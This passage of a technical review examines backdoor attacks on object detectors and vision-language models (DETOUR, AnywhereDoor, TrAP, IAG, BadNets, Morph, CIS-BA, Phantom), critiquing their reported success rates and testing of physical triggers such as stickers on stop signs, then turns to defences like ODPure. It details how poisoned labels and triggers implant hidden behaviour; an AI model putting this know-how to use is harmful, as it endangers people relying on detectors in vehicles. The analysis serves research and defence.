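Liu and colleagues found that a GMA backdoor in DETR worked almost only where the patch had been in training, even though DETR looks well suited to relabeling objects far from the trigger, as GMA requires. DETR's transformer compares every part of the image with every other part. The attack succeeded 85.23% of the time with the patch in the top-left corner, but only 4.45% of the time on average over the grid of 144 positions. A patch that worked fully at six or seven positions and failed at all the others would give about the same average.

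The patch's exact position hardly mattered near the corner. When Liu and colleagues moved the patch in steps of 2, 3 or 4 pixels, the average success rate stayed near 83%, so the patch did not have to line up with the cells into which the detector divides the image. DETR also adds position information to its image features. If the patch never leaves the corner, nothing in training teaches the detector to ignore that information, and it probably learns the patch and its position together.

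Training with the patch in more than one position weakens this link. Alternating it between two positions raised the average from 5.9% to between 17.4% and 47.4%, depending on the pair, though positions far from both still worked poorly.

The trigger in the DETOUR attack is a mug, photographed from several angles. During training, the attacker pastes it into 30% of the images at a random place and size, and changes every label in those images to "person". Liu and colleagues assume the attacker controls training, but the loss function is the ordinary one, so someone who could only poison the data could probably do much the same.

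The table compares DETOUR with the plain corner patch. It also includes untargeted misclassification, in which the attack tries to give each object the label of the next class in the list. A DETR trained without poisoned data had a clean mAP of 72.24. All mAP figures in the table use an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Attack | Clean mAP | ASR at the corner, 50 px | Average over the grid, 50 px | ASR at the corner, 70 px | Average over the grid, 70 px |
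|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch, GMA | 70.54 | 85.23% | 4.45% | 76.60% | 3.74% |
| DETOUR, GMA | 70.19 | 84.72% | 82.60% | 83.97% | 78.50% |
| Corner patch, untargeted | 69.26 | 84.77% | 7.25% | 81.09% | 5.78% |
| DETOUR, untargeted | 70.04 | 83.05% | 79.07% | 82.87% | 74.56% |

Letting the trigger appear anywhere lowered GMA's success at the corner by about half a point and clean mAP by about a third of a point. Random placement caused similarly small losses in Chan and colleagues' earlier experiments with Faster R-CNN.

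DETOUR is also less sensitive to trigger size. In an earlier test with a fixed 50-pixel patch, success fell from 87% to about 70% when Liu and colleagues enlarged the patch to 100 pixels, and to below 10% when they shrank it to 10. A real object shrinks that much in the picture when it is five times as far away. In the table, enlarging the trigger from 50 to 70 pixels lowered the corner patch's success by almost 9 points and DETOUR's by less than one. The table has no DETOUR results for triggers under 50 pixels, where the fixed patch's success fell most.

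A high average success rate across trigger positions can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues added a faint pattern to the image instead of replacing pixels with an opaque patch. With the faintest patterns, the detector reported the target class, "person", wherever they put the trigger. But it labelled only 40% to 60% of objects correctly on clean images, compared with more than 90% when trained with the opaque patch. The detector apparently could not detect the trigger in training, so it learned from the false labels to report "person" too often in general.

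### Problems with the DETOUR figures

Liu and colleagues say that their main experiments used COCO 2017, but they probably used PASCAL VOC 2012, the dataset named for their preliminary tests. The classes in their examples include "aeroplane" and "motorbike", which are VOC names; the COCO names are "airplane" and "motorcycle". The training times don't fit COCO either. Fifty epochs took about 3,870 seconds, or 77 seconds each. COCO has about 118,000 training images, so one graphics card would have had to process some 1,500 images a second. If the main experiments did use VOC, the detector had 20 classes to choose from rather than 80, and the success rates can't be compared directly with COCO results from other studies.

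Two of the accuracy figures look wrong. Averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, mAP on clean images was 53.75 for the detector trained without poison, but the paper gives 53.95 for DETOUR with GMA and 56.94 for DETOUR with untargeted misclassification. Both backdoored detectors had lower mAP than the clean one at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, so they would have to be unusually accurate at the strictest thresholds to have a higher average. In the comparable rows, the average is about 3 points below the figure at 0.75. If the same were true here, the two averages would be near 52 and 51 respectively, slightly below the clean detector's.

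It is also unclear what the success rates measure. One appendix defines ASR as a share of objects, and another as the share of images in which at least one object gets the target label. The second definition is much more lenient. If each attacked object independently had a 50% chance of getting the target label, the attack would succeed on 87.5% of images with three attacked objects. Neither definition requires the original label to disappear.

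### One chosen class or any wrong label

In the DETOUR table, aiming for a particular class generally did not make an attack less successful. At the corner, GMA did slightly better than untargeted misclassification with both attacks, and DETOUR's average over the grid was 3.5 points higher for GMA. The only exceptions were for the corner patch, which did better without a target when tested away from the corner or at 70 pixels.

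The gap was much wider for triggers that cover the whole image. A cartoon picture blended over the image succeeded 63.5% of the time with GMA and 48.9% without a single target class. For vertical stripes, the rates were 77.4% and 51.3%. Clean mAP also fell further without a single target class, to 59.0 with the stripes, compared with 71.2 for GMA.

The likely reason is that GMA is easier to learn, since the detector only has to label every attacked object "person". Under the untargeted rule, it has to recognise each object's class and then apply one of twenty replacements, such as bus to car or car to cat. Any wrong class counts as a success for the untargeted attack, but this looser test evidently does not make up for the harder task. The attacked objects also differ, because GMA excludes real persons and the untargeted attack includes them.

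The comparison is therefore between two training tasks. To isolate how much harder it is to target one particular class, researchers would have to score the same backdoored detector twice, once for the intended label and once for any wrong label. Liu and colleagues do not report how many of the untargeted mistakes produced the intended label.

Changing the target class made little difference. With DETOUR and GMA, the results were:

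| Target class | Clean mAP at IoU 0.5 | ASR at the corner | Average over the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 70.19 | 84.72% | 82.60% |
| Bottle | 70.43 | 87.43% | 86.80% |
| Motorbike | 70.95 | 86.26% | 86.07% |

The paper reports these results carelessly. Its text names "bicycle" as an alternative target where the table lists "bottle", and an appendix gives "motorbike" the highest ASR, at 85.25%. In either version, ASR differs little between target classes, even though the dataset has 12,608 labelled persons and only 653 motorbikes. As in the sheep experiment by Chan and colleagues, persons are among the attacked objects when the target is another class, and they may be easier to relabel than the average object.

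### Choosing the classes after training

DETOUR lets the attacker choose the trigger's position at the time of the attack, but not its effect. *AnywhereDoor* (Lu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor whose effect can be chosen at that point. The attacker can make the same detector miss all objects or only those of one class, mislabel every object, label one class as another, or report objects that aren't there.

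Giving each effect its own trigger would soon overwhelm the detector. AnywhereDoor calculates that a detector with K classes would need K² − K + 4 triggers, which is 384 for VOC and 6,324 for COCO. To avoid this, it has the attacker fill in two lists of zeros and ones, each with one entry per class. The first list marks classes to remove and the second marks classes to add. To turn cars into persons, the attacker marks "car" in the first and "person" in the second. A small network turns each list into a pattern, and the sum of the two patterns is the trigger. For VOC, the detector then has to learn 42 patterns and how they combine.

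The trigger is a 30×30-pixel tile that repeats across the whole image and changes each pixel by at most 5% of its range. Detectors such as Faster R-CNN classify one region at a time, and the repetition ensures that every region of reasonable size contains the pattern. Lu and colleagues train the detector and the pattern networks together on batches in which half the images carry a trigger and altered labels. They also choose the images so that common classes such as "person" are attacked often enough. Otherwise, the many correctly labelled people in other poisoned images would undo what the detector had learned.

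The next table gives the misclassification results. Both success rates in a row come from the same detector, so each row has one clean mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Detector and dataset | Clean mAP, no backdoor | Clean mAP, backdoored | ASR, every object mislabelled | ASR, chosen source and target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 55.9 | 53.1 | 97.8% | 80.6% |
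| DETR, VOC | 63.9 | 61.0 | 99.6% | 83.0% |
| YOLOv3, VOC | 40.0 | 38.1 | 95.6% | 52.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 31.9 | 29.2 | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| DETR, COCO | 25.2 | 22.0 | 98.6% | 59.6% |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 27.3 | 26.1 | 79.6% | 31.4% |

(DETR scored far higher here on VOC than on COCO, which is one more reason to think that DETOUR's clean score of 53.75 comes from VOC.)

Unlike in the DETOUR results, choosing the class seems to make the attack less successful here, with a success rate 17 to 48 points lower for the chosen pair than for general mislabelling. Much of that gap may come from how much the detector has to learn. General mislabelling needs one trigger, while the chosen-pair results are averaged over many pairs, and each trigger has to affect only one source class.

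The two columns also define success differently. For a chosen pair, Lu and colleagues count an object if the detector found it without the trigger and gives it a well-placed box of the target class when the trigger is present, even if the original label remains. For general mislabelling, they count an object if no matching box of the original class remains, so an object that vanished is also a success. The 97.8% for Faster R-CNN therefore includes disappearances as well as redirections, and the 80.6% includes objects with both labels as well as fully redirected ones.

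According to the paper's appendix, the experiments on chosen pairs used only "person", "car", "bus", "bicycle" and "motorbike". Those classes allow 20 ordered pairs, although the main text describes hundreds of combinations and success from any class to any other. In 12 of the 20 pairs, both classes are vehicles, which a detector confuses more readily than, say, a bus and a sheep. The results do not establish that an attacker could pick any of COCO's 6,320 ordered pairs and expect a success rate near 60%.

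Even so, AnywhereDoor clearly improves on simpler methods. On Faster R-CNN with VOC, using a separate trigger for each goal redirected the chosen class only 9.7% of the time. Marksman, an earlier attack that lets the attacker choose among many classes in an image classifier, reached 32.5%. Both had slightly lower clean mAP than AnywhereDoor.

The backdoor lowered clean mAP by 1.2 to 3.2 points, or 4% to 13% of the detector's score without it. DETR on COCO lost the most. These relative losses are larger than DETOUR's loss of about 3% with GMA, though DETOUR's figure uses only the easier IoU threshold.

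The attacker chooses a class rather than an individual object. Because the trigger covers the whole image, it should relabel every car in view. Lu and colleagues list scene-dependent effects as a limitation of the method. They also acknowledge that objects of other classes do not always keep their labels, especially when the attack involves a common class such as "person". The success rates do not include this side effect.

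### A target class defined by a word

An open-vocabulary detector has no fixed list of classes. The user types names such as "ambulance, bus, car", and the detector scores each region of the image for each name by the similarity between the region's features and the numbers that represent the name. The target class is one of the names on the user's list, so the attacker has to make the features of triggered objects more similar to the numbers that represent that name.

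TrAP, the attack in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, plants a backdoor without changing the detector's own weights. The victim hires a contractor to adapt the detector to a few dozen or a few hundred pictures. The contractor trains prompts that enter the network alongside the image and each class name, and optimizes the trigger patch at the same time. The prompts contain about 0.2 million parameters, compared with 21 to 36 million in the tests that retrained parts of the detector itself. The patch sits at the centre of the object. It covers 4% of the object's box at first, so that the detector can learn it more easily, and then shrinks to 1%.

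The main tests used Grounding DINO. "Zero-shot" in the table means the detector received the class names but was not tuned. All mAP figures are averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Most results are means of three runs.

| Images and target class | Clean mAP, zero-shot | Clean mAP, backdoored | mAP with triggers, true labels | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, "bus" | 61.5 | 64.9 | 15.2 | 79% |
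| Aquarium, "jellyfish" | 28.3 | 48.0 | 17.3 | 88% |
| Aerial drone, "car" | 15.1 | 46.0 | 9.6 | 83% |
| Shellfish, "lobster" | 48.9 | 58.5 | 16.5 | 75% |
| Thermal, "person" | 54.2 | 78.2 | 55.0 | 92% |
| Mushrooms, "chanterelle" | 65.8 | 90.2 | 82.3 | 100% |

Clean mAP rose by 3 to 31 points, but the customer paid for that improvement, and honest tuning would also have raised mAP. The study reports results for honest tuning only on the vehicles, where the backdoored detector scored about two points lower than one with honestly tuned text prompts alone and about one point higher than one with honestly tuned image prompts alone. It gives no figure for honest tuning of both prompt types together, which would be the closest match to TrAP.

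The highest success rates are the least convincing. The thermal images contain only dogs and persons, and 92% of the dogs gained the label "person", but mAP against the true labels was 55.0. If "person" had an AP of about 64, as on clean images in the study's disappearance test, then "dog" had about 46, and nearly half of the dogs or more must have also kept their old label somewhere in the output. In the mushroom example in the appendix, the detector labelled the other species a chanterelle even without the trigger, which the study attributes to overfitting on a tiny dataset. The vehicle, aquarium and shellfish results deserve more weight because each rests on more than a hundred test images.

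The attack depends more on the image prompts than on the text prompts, probably because the trigger is in the image. On the vehicles, a backdoor in the text prompts alone succeeded 8% of the time, one in the image prompts alone 64%, and one in both 79%. This does not hold for every detector, since text tuning alone reached 77% on GLIP, another open-vocabulary detector.

TrAP as a whole did better on GLIP, with attack success rates (ASR) of 84% to 100%. However, the main text and the appendix report different results for the two smallest datasets. For the drone pictures, one table gives an ASR of 89% and a clean mAP of 38.4, while the other gives an ASR of 77% and a clean mAP of 21.6.

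Trigger size had a fairly small effect on success. A patch half as wide and high as the object succeeded 90% of the time, and one a twentieth as wide and high succeeded 75% of the time. According to the study, the gradual shrinking during training raised success from 75% to 79% for the standard patch. But the standard method scores 75% elsewhere in the appendix, so that gain may just be variation between runs.

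The attack's success depended on the wording of the class name. With "bus" on the list, the attack succeeded 79% of the time. Replacing it with "buses" lowered this to 71%, "omnibus" to 49% and "a bus" to 4%, while clean mAP fell by at most 2 points. The backdoor was tied more to one representation of the word than to the concept of a bus. The study suggests that an attacker could avoid this by training on several wordings.

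Rewording the class name as "a bus" prevented most of the counted redirections but did not restore correct detection. mAP was 62.9 on clean images and 29.4 on triggered ones. Because mAP is averaged over five classes, errors on buses alone could lower it by at most 20 points, so accuracy on the other vehicles must have fallen too. The detector may have missed some of them and labelled others "a bus" with a score below the 0.5 that the ASR requires.

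### One object in place of another

In visual grounding, the user describes an object in words and a vision-language model returns the coordinates of a box around it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *IAG*, planted a backdoor that makes the model return the box of a different object, which the attacker picks for each image. In one example, the user asks for the French fries and the model locates the hamburger. This attack moves the box to another object, whereas redirection in a detector leaves the box in place and changes its class label. In both cases, the attacker substitutes a chosen object for the right one.

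Li and colleagues train a network together with the model, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The network takes an image and a description of the attacker's object and generates a faint pattern that covers the whole image. On four collections of photographs and three models, the attack succeeded 35% to 68% of the time, counting a success when the returned box had an IoU above 0.5 with the attacker's object. On web pages, where a screen can contain hundreds of buttons and links, it succeeded 26% to 35% of the time, even though the test only required the centre of the box to fall inside the attacker's element. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.9 points.

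These rates are far below those for a fixed target class, and Li and colleagues attribute this to the many objects and descriptions the model never saw in training. They are still well above chance, since choosing an object at random matched the attacker's choice less than 10% of the time.

The study also tested a trigger optimized against a model with no backdoor, a control that many redirection experiments lack. On RefCOCO, a standard set of photographs with descriptions, that trigger succeeded about 4% of the time on two models, compared with 59% and 67% with the backdoor. On Flickr30k Entities, another set of photographs with descriptions, it succeeded about 17% of the time, compared with 40% and 46%, so some of the success there may come from the trigger itself rather than the backdoor.

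## Tests with physical triggers

Most of the experiments so far added the trigger to existing images digitally. Such a trigger looks much the same every time, apart from its size. A sticker on a real sign looks different from frame to frame as light, viewing angle, distance and motion blur vary. A detector that learned the trigger from edited images may therefore not recognise the physical trigger.

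### A yellow note on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) included a physical test in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced backdoors to image recognition. They trained Faster R-CNN on 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They pasted a picture near the bottom of stop signs in these images and changed the label to "speed limit". The picture was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, scaled to about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The annotations did not record viewing angles, so the pasted picture stayed flat even on signs at an angle to the camera.

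| Trigger | Stop signs reported as speed-limit signs | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, stop signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – | 90.0% | 89.7% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 88.4% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 89.9% | 84.7% |

*BadNets* says in its introduction that clean accuracy fell by less than 1%. That holds for the yellow square and the flower, but with the bomb it fell by 2.9 points. The overall figure also doesn't show that accuracy fell more on speed-limit signs, the target class (3.6 to 12 points), than on stop signs (at most 1.9 points).

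Gu and colleagues trained another detector to give any sign with a yellow square a random wrong label. Its accuracy on such signs was 1.3%, so almost 99% of them lost their correct label, whereas 90.3% of stop signs received the chosen label in the targeted attack. Success was easier to achieve in the random attack because it included ordinary errors, and even the detector without a backdoor got 18% of signs with the square wrong. In the targeted attack, a stop sign that the detector misses counts as a failure. Training with random labels also reduced clean accuracy more, by 3.6 points against 0.7 for the targeted attack. In the last convolutional layer of the random-label detector, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that responded only when the trigger was in the image.

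The researchers stuck a standard yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector identified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They tested only one photograph, and one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, at the usual 95% statistical confidence level.

### Signs filmed from a moving car

Seven years later, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran a far larger test in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*. Poisoning the training data with digital triggers, the usual method, did not produce effective real-world attacks on detectors, although it does on image classifiers.

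No public dataset showed physical triggers under difficult conditions, so Doan and colleagues filmed their own and released it as DriveByFlyBy. It has 44 videos with more than 32,000 frames, some of them without triggers. They filmed traffic signs with a Samsung Galaxy phone on a car's dashboard as they drove past at 30 to 80 km/h, at distances from 60 metres down to 10. Some signs carried a blue Post-it note, and others a flower sticker. They filmed cars from 20 metres above with a GoPro on a drone. The triggers for these videos were target-shaped or multicoloured stickers on top of the cars.

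In the published demonstrations by Doan and colleagues, a detector reports eight kinds of sign, including stop, give-way and 80 km/h signs, as a 110 km/h sign. Another video shows a detector reporting cars as motorcycles. These clips show that a real sticker can redirect a detector when the camera is moving, but they don't show how often the attack succeeds.

The number of frames also makes the dataset look larger than it is. A car takes six seconds to go from 60 metres away to 10 at 30 km/h, and just over two seconds at 80 km/h. Every frame in that time shows the same sign with the same sticker, so the evidence is closer to a few dozen trials than to 32,000. All the signs were filmed with one phone and all the cars with one drone camera, so the dataset cannot show how much the result depends on the camera.

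Distance and angle are probably the main difficulty. A sticker 60 metres away appears a sixth as wide as the same sticker at 10 metres. In physical tests of their attack that disables detection, Zhang and colleagues varied the distance from 1 to 5 metres and the angle from 15° to 165°. Triggers with a fixed pattern became much less reliable as the distance or angle changed. A real basketball stayed effective when they trained the detector on the general look of a basketball instead of one fixed picture. Liu and colleagues photographed their mug from several angles for the same reason.

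Doan and colleagues propose a different remedy called Morphing, or Morph in later work. As Dunnett and colleagues describe it, the attacker keeps a collection of fake objects with images of physical triggers. The method divides each training scene into a grid and, with a set probability, adds a triggered object to each empty cell. This puts the trigger in many more places than editing only the objects already in the scene would.

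Doan and colleagues call the method remarkably successful and report that it works even when the training images have correct labels. If this result includes redirection, it is an exception, because correct labels normally make redirection much harder.

### Two labels on the same filmed sign

Dunnett and colleagues tested their detectors on the Physical Traffic Sign Dataset (PTSD), a set of sign images that Doan and colleagues had collected. The detectors had been trained on the Mapillary street photographs with a digital blue square as the trigger, chosen to match the blue note on the real signs.

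In each pair of figures below, the first is again the average for the fixed arrangements of the square (high, low and both), and the second is the result for random placement. Dunnett and colleagues tested each fixed-position detector on signs with the note in the matching arrangement, and the random-position detector on signs with all three arrangements.

| Detector | Attack | ASR | TDR | Completely redirected |
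|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | BadDet | 79.8% / 73.5% | 81.2% / 84.3% | 0–19% / 0–16% |
| FCOS | BadDet+ | 85.2% / 80.6% | 44.4% / 39.7% | 41–56% / 41–60% |
| FCOS | Morph | 76.7% / 56.5% | 82.7% / 83.9% | 0–17% / 0–16% |
| Faster R-CNN | BadDet | 94.1% / 97.8% | 99.0% / 99.5% | 0–1% / 0–1% |
| Faster R-CNN | BadDet+ | 89.8% / 85.8% | 26.8% / 28.8% | 63–73% / 57–71% |
| Faster R-CNN | Morph | 75.7% / 49.8% | 84.0% / 90.4% | 0–16% / 0–10% |
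| DINO | BadDet | 79.8% / 75.2% | 22.2% / 28.7% | 58–78% / 47–71% |
| DINO | BadDet+ | 81.5% / 80.8% | 18.5% / 19.0% | 63–81% / 62–81% |
| DINO | Morph | 42.1% / 14.4% | 34.3% / 81.9% | 8–42% / 0–14% |
| YOLOv5 | BadDet | 82.1% / 81.2% | 21.8% / 17.9% | 60–78% / 63–81% |
| YOLOv5 | BadDet+ | 67.7% / 67.4% | 30.9% / 34.6% | 37–68% / 33–65% |
| YOLOv5 | Morph | 73.7% / 66.6% | 30.1% / 41.6% | 44–70% / 25–58% |

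BadDet on Faster R-CNN had the highest ASR of the physical attacks in the table, 94.06% with fixed triggers. However, its TDR was 99.01%, so the detector still gave nearly every sign its true label, and at least 93% of signs received both the true label and the target label. BadDet+, which adds a penalty on the original class during training, had a slightly lower ASR of 89.80% and a much lower TDR of 26.79%. Ordinary misses probably explain little of the low TDR under BadDet+, since the signs are evidently easy to detect, given BadDet's high TDR.

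Even with the penalty, redirection was much less complete on filmed signs than on edited images. On FCOS with fixed triggers, BadDet+ completely redirected 90% to 93% of digitally triggered signs but only 41% to 56% of filmed ones. Its ASR was 11 points lower on the filmed signs, and its TDR was 38 points higher. On Faster R-CNN, ASR was 8 points lower and TDR was 23 points higher. A real note still makes these detectors report the target class most of the time, but it is much worse than a digital trigger at removing the original class, which requires every prediction on the sign to drop that class.

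YOLOv5 is again the exception. With fixed triggers, BadDet had an ASR 14 points higher than BadDet+ and a TDR 9 points lower. The two attacks had similar results on DINO. An attacker who can only alter the training data can therefore completely redirect more than half of the filmed signs on two of the four detectors, at least when the trigger is in positions used in training.

That result is hard to reconcile with Doan and colleagues' general conclusion that digital poisoning fails in the real world. The choice of detector may explain part of the disagreement. Their conclusion holds up well on FCOS and Faster R-CNN if success requires replacing the old label, not just adding a new one.

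An attacker cannot place a real sticker with pixel precision, so the results for random training matter in practice. For BadDet+, both ASR and TDR stayed within five points of the values for detectors trained on one arrangement. A single backdoor therefore did almost as well as three specialised ones, though the test covered only three arrangements of one blue trigger.

The rates also do not show how the errors are spread over time. An ASR of 85% could mean that 85 of 100 signs have the wrong label throughout the approach, or that every sign has it in 85% of the frames. In the second case, a vehicle that combines several frames would have many chances to read the sign correctly. Dunnett and colleagues also do not report the usual controls, which are how an unpoisoned detector labels these signs and how the backdoored ones label them without the note.

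### Why Morph did worse in the re-test

In the re-test, Morph's ASR on filmed signs ranged from 14% to 77%, although Doan and colleagues present it as the solution to the problem with physical triggers. Duplicate labels can't explain the low rates, because a detection of the chosen class counts toward ASR whether or not the original label remains.

The trigger is a more likely cause. Dunnett and colleagues used the same small blue square for all the methods they compared on these signs. If this flat square replaced the images of physical triggers that Morph normally relies on, the re-test left out much of what was supposed to make Morph work on real objects.

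The scenes also differ. According to Dunnett and colleagues, Morph needs sparse scenes and a carefully chosen set of fake objects, and busy streets leave fewer empty cells to fill. But a shortage of poisoned objects probably doesn't fully explain the results, because raising the probability of filling a cell barely changed them. The re-test also sorted signs into broad classes, whereas in the demonstrations by Doan and colleagues the detector labels specific signs as one specific speed limit. Running Morph with its own triggers and fake objects on the Mapillary images would help separate these causes.

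Some of the re-test results fit the method's purpose. Morph had a higher ASR on filmed signs than on edited images for every detector and both kinds of placement. On FCOS with fixed trigger placement, for example, its ASR was 60.0% on edited images and 76.7% on filmed signs. BadDet and BadDet+ had lower ASRs on filmed signs in every case except BadDet on Faster R-CNN with random placement.

Dunnett and colleagues write that both of their other attacks outperform Morph on the filmed signs, but their figures show an exception on YOLOv5 with fixed triggers. There, Morph had a higher ASR than BadDet+ and a slightly lower TDR, though its clean mAP was almost five points lower. On DINO with fixed triggers, at least 23% of the signs received neither the target label nor the original one, so part of Morph's effect there was closer to disappearance or general confusion.

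### A person under an umbrella

A trigger made of an arrangement of objects avoids a problem with small stickers, whose patterns fade with distance. In the CIS-BA attack by Zhao and colleagues, the trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead. A simple program searches the COCO annotations for people and umbrellas whose boxes match this arrangement, and the attacker changes the label of each such person to "stop sign". The images stay unchanged, so the attacker needs access only to the labels, which a company that annotates images for a customer would have.

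The search found 3,645 suitable pairs in 1,779 of the 118,287 training images, a poisoning rate of 1.5%. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained detectors with mostly default settings, YOLOv3 for 10 epochs and YOLOv8 for 15. At an IoU of 0.5, clean mAP fell from 68.86 to 67.96 on YOLOv3 and from 67.74 to 67.56 on YOLOv8. In a separate test on one video, the attack's success rate levelled off once the poisoning rate passed 0.9%.

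The tests of the detectors used nine videos shot on an iPhone 13. Six vary the light, distance and viewing angle while the person holds the umbrella steadily overhead. In the other three, the umbrella moves in and out of the positions that meet the rule, and different people and umbrellas appear.

| Test | YOLOv3 | YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady umbrella, average misclassification | 99.67% | 99.18% |
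| Steady umbrella, lowest of six videos | 98.65% | 95.70% |
| Moving umbrella, average misclassification | 97.96% | 96.56% |
| Moving umbrella, lowest of three videos | 95.68% | 92.47% |
| False triggers, highest of three videos | 1.47% | 10.99% |

These are the highest physical success rates in any of the studies, and they held at distances of up to 17 metres and as the person turned through a full circle. But Zhao and colleagues count a frame as a success when the detector gives the person any wrong class. Given the training labels, that class was probably "stop sign" in most cases. A map of YOLOv3's internal scores supports this, but only for one image. The "stop sign" score is high on the person under the umbrella and low on two others nearby. The success rates also do not measure how often the detector reported a person in the same place as well.

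About 90 of the roughly 100 false activations on YOLOv8 came from a single video, which used a different umbrella. The average false trigger rate doesn't show this concentration. At 60 frames per second, those 90 frames last 1.5 seconds. In most of the failed and falsely triggered frames, the umbrella's edges were very close to the limits of the rule. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a larger umbrella to keep the arrangement further from those limits.

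The attack can also redirect the person and the umbrella at once. After training with the target classes "stop sign" and "boat", YOLOv3 misclassified both objects in 99.99% of the frames in the three videos with a moving umbrella. Redirecting only the person succeeded less often, at 97.96%. The joint attack is the stricter test, so its higher success rate probably reflects variation between training runs or the clearer signal from two changed labels.

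The nine videos last less than five minutes in total. They were all shot on one phone and use one trigger rule. The three with a moving umbrella include only two people and two umbrellas, in the same indoor light and at the same distance. The high rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would work with other people, umbrellas, cameras or streets.

An everyday trigger also has a drawback for the attacker, because people holding umbrellas overhead in the rain can set off the backdoor by accident. If COCO's 5,000 validation images resemble its training images, about 75 of them already contain the trigger, which is too few to affect clean mAP much. But a customer who used the detector on a rainy street would encounter the fault.

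### A pedestrian in front of a car

*Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) also uses a relation between objects as the trigger. When a person and a car overlap enough in the picture, the detector reports the person as a pizza. The attack exploits non-maximum suppression (NMS). During training, the attacker adds a box with the target class on the right side of the person and leaves the original annotation in place. An extra loss term trains the detector to score the car highest, the person next and the target class lowest.

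At test time, non-maximum suppression (NMS) probably removes the person's box because it overlaps the high-scoring car box, and keeps the "pizza" box because it overlaps the car less. This explanation holds only if NMS compares boxes of different classes, which common implementations do not do. *Phantom* reports that the attack fails on detectors without NMS, such as DETR, and that it is highly sensitive to the size and position of the trigger object.

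On edited COCO images, the misclassification attack succeeded 81.5% to 89.2% of the time across four YOLO detectors, and clean mAP fell by at most 0.2 points. Every COCO success rate in the supplement's tables matches a whole number of successes out of 65, so the test probably covered only about 65 cases. With so few cases, a measured rate of 83.1% is compatible with a true rate between about 72% and 90%. The outdoor tests used real cars and pedestrians, but the supplement shows example pictures from them without success rates. One of these tests varies the target class at random, and the detector labels the same person as a car, a handbag and other things.

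### Detectors in actual use

In all of these tests, the researchers planted the backdoor themselves and then ran the detector on their own photographs or recordings. Huo and colleagues say they did not target any deployed system. Gu and colleagues made sure no cars were nearby when they photographed the stop sign, and removed the note afterwards. The experiments are therefore evidence that a physical trigger captured by a camera can activate a planted backdoor, but not that any detector in use contains one.

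*BadNets* comes closest to addressing deployment because it also examined how developers obtain pretrained models. Gu and colleagues found that the usual routes often gave an attacker the chance to substitute a backdoored model for the real one. Their evidence of this opportunity dates from 2017 and comes from examining how models were supplied, not from finding a backdoor in one.

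## What tests of defences show about redirection

A defender can check each image that reaches the detector, inspect the detector before using it, or retrain it to remove a possible backdoor. Tests of these defences often combine results for redirection with results for attacks that make objects disappear or create false ones, or measure only whether the detector stops giving the target label. A defence can do well on such a test even if the detector still fails to label a car correctly.

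### Checking images as they arrive

Chan and colleagues proposed a defence called Detector Cleanse alongside their attacks in 2022. It mixes features of clean objects into each detected box and measures how much the class scores change. Mixing part of a dog into the box around an ordinary car should make the detector less certain of "car". If a trigger is producing the label, the scores may hardly change, and the defence treats this stability as a warning sign.

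TRACE, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Test-time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, also looks for suspicious consistency, in this case when the image is transformed. Dunnett and colleagues object to how much computation it needs. They say it requires one search for redirection and another for disappearance, and that each search runs the detector several times on every image.

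Both methods can only reject an image, which leaves a vehicle with no detections for that moment. *ODPure* presents a method meant to repair the image instead. It makes 45 damaged copies by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths each. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, then restores the detail in each copy, and the detector runs on all of them. Real objects should appear in the same place in most copies, while a label that depends on the trigger should appear inconsistently. The method groups overlapping boxes of the same class, discards groups with too few members and keeps the highest-scoring box from each remaining group.

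The misclassification tests used a 29-pixel chessboard, the same trigger as the RMA tests in *BadDet*, with "person" as the target class. All mAP figures use an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector and dataset | Clean mAP | mAP with trigger, before | ASR, before | mAP with trigger, after | ASR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, VOC | 76.4 | 8.2 | 87.7% | 80.5 | 2.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 79.3 | 44.9 | 94.6% | 78.1 | 17.4% |
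| YOLOv5, COCO | 52.8 | 0.4 | 94.6% | 52.0 | 1.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 49.7 | 6.3 | 91.9% | 47.0 | 16.3% |

The recovery in mAP matters as much as the fall in ASR. AP cannot exceed recall, so an mAP of 52.0 means that the detector again gave objects their original labels about as often as it normally does. A defence can lower ASR without restoring mAP to this level. ZIP, a purification method designed for image classifiers, cut ASR to 2.8% on the same COCO detector, but mAP was only 30.6.

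Redirection was easier to undo than disappearance on YOLOv5, where 20.8% to 25.4% of disappearance attacks still succeeded. The difference was smaller on Faster R-CNN, where 18.9% to 28.0% of disappearance attacks still succeeded. The success rate of generation attacks fell to zero in every test.

On VOC, YOLOv5 scored a higher mAP after the repair than on untouched clean images. *ODPure* attributes such gains to the restoration step, which also repairs defects such as compression artefacts. Combining detections from 45 copies may also raise the score. Either effect could hide some remaining damage from the backdoor, so the mAP on clean images put through the same process would be a fairer baseline.

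The tests of the defence's individual steps covered only disappearance attacks. Without the restoration step, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 88% to 95%, so corrupting the image and voting on the results did little on their own. The same may be true for redirection attacks, but these tests don't show that.

### Searching a detector for its trigger

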